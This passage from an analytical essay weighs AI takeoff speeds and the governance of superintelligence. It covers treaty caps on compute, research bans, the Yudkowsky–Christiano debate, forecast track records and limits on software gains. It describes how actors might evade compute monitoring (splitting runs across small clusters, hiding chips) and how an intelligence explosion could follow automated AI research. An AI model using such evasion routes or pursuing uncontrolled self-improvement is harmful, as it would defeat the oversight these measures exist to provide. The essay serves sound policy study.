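Forethought's argument has the opposite implication for *AI 2040*. Larger training runs would make the advantages of scale-dependent methods obvious, so if a programme tried to slow algorithmic progress while expanding compute, the expansion would undermine the slowdown.

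That is a serious problem for the plan's schedule, but perhaps less of one for its security. If a method helps mainly in enormous runs, regulators can forbid its use in the data centres they monitor, so they don't have to stop people from discovering it. A secret project with far fewer chips would gain much less from it. The plan would then depend on governments being willing to refuse large, obvious improvements year after year.

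### Could governments enforce these limits, and should they?

Chips are the easier part to control because frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive, and a few factories make nearly all of the best ones. Governments would still have to find smuggled chips and those that armies kept at secret sites. Developers might also learn to spread one large run over many small clusters, each below the legal limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or looking for unusual internet traffic, but a determined country might evade these measures.

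Research is harder to police. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. Barnett thinks it helps that fairly few people can advance the frontier, because others might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But researchers can move abroad, and governments may refuse to open classified programmes to a rival. If AI systems could do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would achieve little.

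Supporters point to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties are a good precedent for inspecting data centres but a weaker one for monitoring research, because inspectors can count missiles but have no way to detect ideas that a team chooses not to report.

A research ban would also restrict scientific freedom far more than a rule about large computers does. The same improvement in training could make a dangerous model cheaper to train and help a hospital build a diagnostic tool. Officials would have to decide which mathematical ideas people may publish, often before anyone knew their uses. A government could abuse that power, and secrecy would make it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes or study safety. According to Forethought, even Scher and colleagues call such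 a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea".

Supporters of these restrictions reply that superintelligence is an exceptional danger and that the rules would cover only research that leads towards it or weakens verification. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such enforcement to stopping someone who tries to enrich uranium in a garage. But enrichment needs unusual materials and equipment, while a researcher can develop an algorithm on an ordinary computer. How much freedom a society should give up depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the ban would work. The case for monitoring large computing clusters is much stronger than the case for restricting research, because monitoring affects fewer people and inspectors can check whether they comply.

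### If a few chips were enough

Byrnes expects both approaches to fail. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that once researchers have developed a brain-like algorithm, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world will be able to train a superintelligence with it. Knowing where every giant data centre is would then help only slightly. His low estimate for the training is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the treaty's cap. Sixteen H100s could do that in about five weeks, and a group with so few chips wouldn't have to keep them in a monitored facility.

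He doesn't think a research ban would fill the gap. The work he worries about is experiments with toy models, which researchers publish freely online, so a ban aimed at companies that build language models could miss it entirely. He writes that regulating this work would be "a hell of an ask", and he considers such regulation so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

A reply in *introduction for and reactions to plan a* says that sudden architectural improvements that work with far less compute than frontier models use have been rare. Its author would worry more if there were a reason to expect *AI 2040*'s plan to increase the effort spent looking for them. A strict cap on training would be such a reason, because researchers who could no longer build larger models would have a strong incentive to look for methods that need fewer chips, and some of the people who now work on scaling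 might join them.

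## Why do forecasters disagree about how large the gains could be?

Forecasters disagree largely because they compare AI with different past technologies. Some compare it with industries such as computer chips, where competing companies made steady improvements. Others compare it with the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, which did something no earlier version could do. Since 2021 language models have improved fairly smoothly, though faster than many forecasters expected. That record is good evidence about ordinary progress but weak evidence about an advance nobody has made yet. Many published forecast dates also can't be compared directly because they refer to different events.

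### Can a decisive idea go unnoticed in a rich field?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one and profit from it. Companies search hard for valuable improvements, so they should already have found the easy ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the decisive idea could lie just outside the research that everyone is funding.

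Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this question online. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's view leaves no room in AI for what the investor Peter Thiel calls a "secret", something people could find out but mostly haven't looked for. On Christiano's view, as Yudkowsky described it, nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

Yudkowsky's favourite examples are inventions that had no partly successful earlier version. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their 1903 aeroplane. No cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average, a reaction that starts with one neutron produces about 1,000 in total before dying out. If each releases 1.001, the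 reaction grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations.

Christiano answered some of these examples in a follow-up discussion. He, Cotra and Yudkowsky agreed that part of their dispute was whether AI is more like an "innovation" or an "industry". Christiano said the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and aviation became an industry along the way. He accepted that the atomic bomb was the closest case to what Yudkowsky expects, but building it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

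Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet only people build spacecraft, which Yudkowsky takes as proof that a small change to a mind can add a huge range of abilities. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for millions of years. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar once it noticed, but few companies would make that mistake. The human example shows that small changes can have very large effects, but not that thousands of well-paid researchers would overlook one.

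AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, is the hardest case for Christiano because he accepts that its successors were far ahead of the trend. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano's best guess, after considering flaws in the ratings and the extra computing power, was about ten years ahead.

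He attributes the jump to how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it. This is plausible, but it depends on how broadly one defines the field. Many companies were spending billions on better software at the time, but few were working on Go. A neglected area of AI research could be in the same position today.

### How the earlier forecasts turned out

Investment has moved towards Christiano's forecast. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and expected both it and AI revenues to reach trillions. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model, because he thought regulation would keep AI from earning that much. Neither research spending nor revenue has reached the trillions, but Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year,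 up 77%. Christiano had said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Capital spending, which is not the same as research spending, has grown much more slowly than that.

Christiano also expected programming assistants to go from nearly useless to very useful in small steps, which is roughly what happened. But his revenue estimate was much too low. He suggested that OpenAI's Codex might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would have brought it to about $160 million by 2025. Anthropic said that Claude Code, a rival product, reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion within six months of its public release that year. Yudkowsky had named programming as a likely source of a sudden jump in revenue. Christiano also predicted that competitors would erode Nvidia's large markup on its chips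 and that its shares would lag behind those of other AI companies. That forecast looks poor too. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion.

The evidence from new methods supports Christiano more. OpenAI's o1 was about eight to twelve months ahead of the old trend, and DeepSeek released a rival within months. AlphaZero's lead over its trend was about ten times as large as o1's, so jumps may have become smaller as more money entered the field. The evidence from the transformer is mixed. Christiano said in 2021 that it was not a huge jump compared with making models larger. Gundlach and colleagues have since estimated that it produced a gain of several hundred times at large scale, but developers got that gain gradually as their budgets grew.

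In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave another example, EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from very little play. It struck him as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view, according to the transcript of their discussion. Five years later, EfficientZero has not led to a comparable jump in general-purpose AI.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made one formal bet, on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had won gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the conditions as two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that the models that won gold that year all failed problem 6.

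Yudkowsky won the bet, but only modestly. He had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted them equally before should now trust Yudkowsky's judgement on such questions twice as much as Christiano's. That is one bit of evidence, a way of scoring the bet that Christiano accepted in his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The result also shows that mathematical ability arrived early, but not whether it arrived suddenly.

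Other forecasts have missed in both directions:

- Ajeya Cotra's well-known model once gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. According to Epoch AI, this may have been more than a decade too late, because she underestimated software progress. Her more recent estimate is in the 2030s.
- *AI 2027* was too fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. One large miss was SWE-bench Verified, a programming test on which the scenario expected a score of 85% by mid-2025.
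- Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents didn't work well and would need another decade. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that two months later he had tried newer programming agents and felt further behind as a programmer than ever before. He had changed his mind about the tools, which is not the same as a new date for AGI.
- AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range, and two did.

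Most of these errors concern speed. Yudkowsky's main claim has not yet been tested, because he expects the discontinuity when AI becomes good enough to improve itself, and smooth progress before then is compatible with his view. Christiano complained in 2021 that if both views predict the same events until the end, nobody should count those events in Yudkowsky's favour.

### How long until the next paradigm?

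Scott Alexander's estimate in Astral Codex Ten of the wait for a new paradigm uses Lindy's law, which follows from one assumption. Suppose the last comparable advance came *t* years ago, the whole wait lasts *T* years, and today is a random moment within it. Then the share of the wait already behind us, *t*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within *x* years if that share is at least *t*/(*t* + *x*), which has probability

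1 − *t*/(*t* + *x*) = *x*/(*t* + *x*)

The answer therefore depends heavily on which past advance counts as comparable:

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Training on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
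| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the transformer and deep learning because they match what prominent sceptics think is wrong. Yann LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects language models as a route to AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, thinks AGI will have to combine deep learning with something else. Even if Marcus is right, Alexander estimates a 25% chance of the required advance within about five years. If AI needed an idea as basic as multi-layer networks, it would take 20 years to reach the same chance.

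The formula also treats every year as equally productive, although far more people work on AI now than in 2017. Suppose research effort doubles every three years and discoveries come in proportion to effort. Researchers would then do slightly more work in the next three years than they did in the past nine. If we apply Lindy's law to work instead of time, the chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years rises from 25% to 53%.

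Ideas may also get harder to find. If the difficulty grows as fast as the effort, the two cancel out and the chance stays at 25%. If difficulty grows so much faster that total progress halves every three years, the chance falls to about 7%. Alexander thinks the two usually cancel out in other fields, but he expects AI to do better because its workforce has grown so quickly and AI systems will soon join it. He may be right, but the chance ranges from 7% to 53% depending on this judgement.

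An advance as important as the transformer might not be the one needed for AGI, so the 25% is better read as the chance of a major new method than of AGI.

Alexander's argument supports an early date more than a sudden jump. He thinks leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while they can still improve language models by making them larger. If that stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. He then expects progress to resume from where language models stopped, at about the same rate. Christiano's view is similar, but in *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that a new method would quickly exceed the old trend. Alexander's argument also assumes that a good enough proposal will already be available when companies need it.

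### What today's dates refer to

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from the public. The table lists dates from both, along with other forecasts already discussed and two estimates of how much progress AI could make after it automates its own research.

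| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| Byrnes, 2025 | Brain-like AGI | Probably 2030–2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
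| Anson Ho | Software becomes 100,000 times as efficient in one year | About 15%, if AI automates AI research |
| Davidson and Houlden | More than three years of AI progress in under one year | About 60%, if AI automates AI research |

Under the institute's definition, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that this has happened. Its median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If we treat the two medians as one person's view, the chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. A model could be extremely dangerous to computer networks long before it met this standard. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

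Metaculus has two questions. The easier one mostly requires passing a set of tests, while the harder one also requires robotic skill, such as assembling a complicated model car. The four years between their forecast dates therefore partly reflect how long forecasters think physical work will take.

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on the growth of time horizons and a model of how AI speeds up AI research. When the group graded its 2025 predictions, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year later. His colleague Eli Lifland expected automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence two years after that. The group moved its dates earlier during 2026. Such forecasts can change quickly because a small change in the doubling time, repeated over several doublings, moves the predicted date by years.

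Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects the opposite. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that developers got much of their recent progress by greatly increasing reasoning training and the computation behind each answer, and that neither can keep growing at that rate. OpenAI's smaller gain from its tenfold increase for o3 fits this argument. But Ord's forecast assumes that developers mostly scale up existing methods, so a new method could prove it wrong even if he is right about the existing ones.

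LeCun's and Marcus's claims are about what language models can become, and neither implies that AI as a whole will progress slowly. The second International AI Safety Report describes a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030. That range is too wide for choosing a date, but it fairly reflects how divided the experts are.

### How much room is left?

A large gain is possible only if today's software is far from the best possible. Physics sets a minimum energy for some computing operations, which limits chips, but no known law sets the smallest number of operations needed to learn biology or hacking.

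Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought start with the human brain. They compare the computation in AI training with that in a human lifetime of learning, and then guess how far people are from the best possible learner. They estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or between a million and ten quadrillion times, after AI can do all AI research itself. Even the low end would take about 6 years at the ordinary rate of 10× a year, or about 13 years if the ordinary rate is 3×.

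Both steps are very uncertain. Estimates of the brain's own computation differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, as the earlier comparison with training runs showed. The second step isn't based on any measurement, because nobody has seen a general learner better than a human. We can reasonably expect that one is possible, since a brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on about 20 watts and learn from one life at a time. But we can't infer from these limits whether the remaining gain is tenfold or a trillionfold.

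Ho is more pessimistic than Davidson and Houlden mainly because he expects a shortage of computing power for experiments and training to slow automated researchers down. The limit explains less of the disagreement, since his 100,000-fold gain is five orders of magnitude, which fits within even the low end of their range. By the conversion used earlier for sudden gains, it equals about three to four years of ordinary progress in compute and software combined. Davidson and Houlden give an event of similar size about a 60% chance, while Ho gives his about 15%.

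The distant limits of software progress matter even less for the danger considered here. Models went from always failing Zero Energy to always solving it in one ordinary generation, so a further gain of 10× or 100× could be important even if software never improved again.

### Where the two sides would have to change their minds

Nobody holds every view in one column of this table. Alexander, for example, expects a new paradigm fairly soon but thinks it will continue the old trend.

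| Question | Those who expect large or sudden gains | Those who expect smaller or gradual gains |
|---|---|---|
| Can a decisive method stay hidden in a well-funded field? | Yes. *Against this:* each important new method first appears in weak versions that several companies already know about. | Rarely. *Against this:* a small team beats leading models with a hundredth of the compute, and no weaker version came first. |
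| Does a new method need years of refinement? | No, perhaps a few dozen person-years. *Against this:* a promising brain-like method improves slowly despite heavy investment. | Yes. *Against this:* such a method goes from toy problems to expert work within months. |
| Can automated researchers make fast progress on a fixed stock of chips? | Yes. *Against this:* their gains fade quickly unless they get more chips. | Only briefly. *Against this:* efficiency keeps doubling at a steady or faster pace while compute for experiments stays flat. |
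| Do smooth average scores hide sudden dangerous abilities? | Often. *Against this:* success on realistic attacks rises a little with each model. | Seldom, if testers measure the right thing. *Against this:* models repeatedly go from never to always solving tasks that testers expected to last. |
| Can language models learn unfamiliar work without large amounts of specialist data? | Yes, with a few additions such as memory. *Against this:* agents with much better memory still repeat their mistakes. | No. *Against this:* a released model becomes expert in a new job through its own experience. |

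The question of how much automated researchers could improve algorithms with a fixed supply of chips may be the easiest to answer soon, because a company could run the experiment now. The company would give automated researchers a constant amount of computing power for several months and measure how much less training compute their methods need at several model sizes. Outsiders would learn the result only if the company published it.
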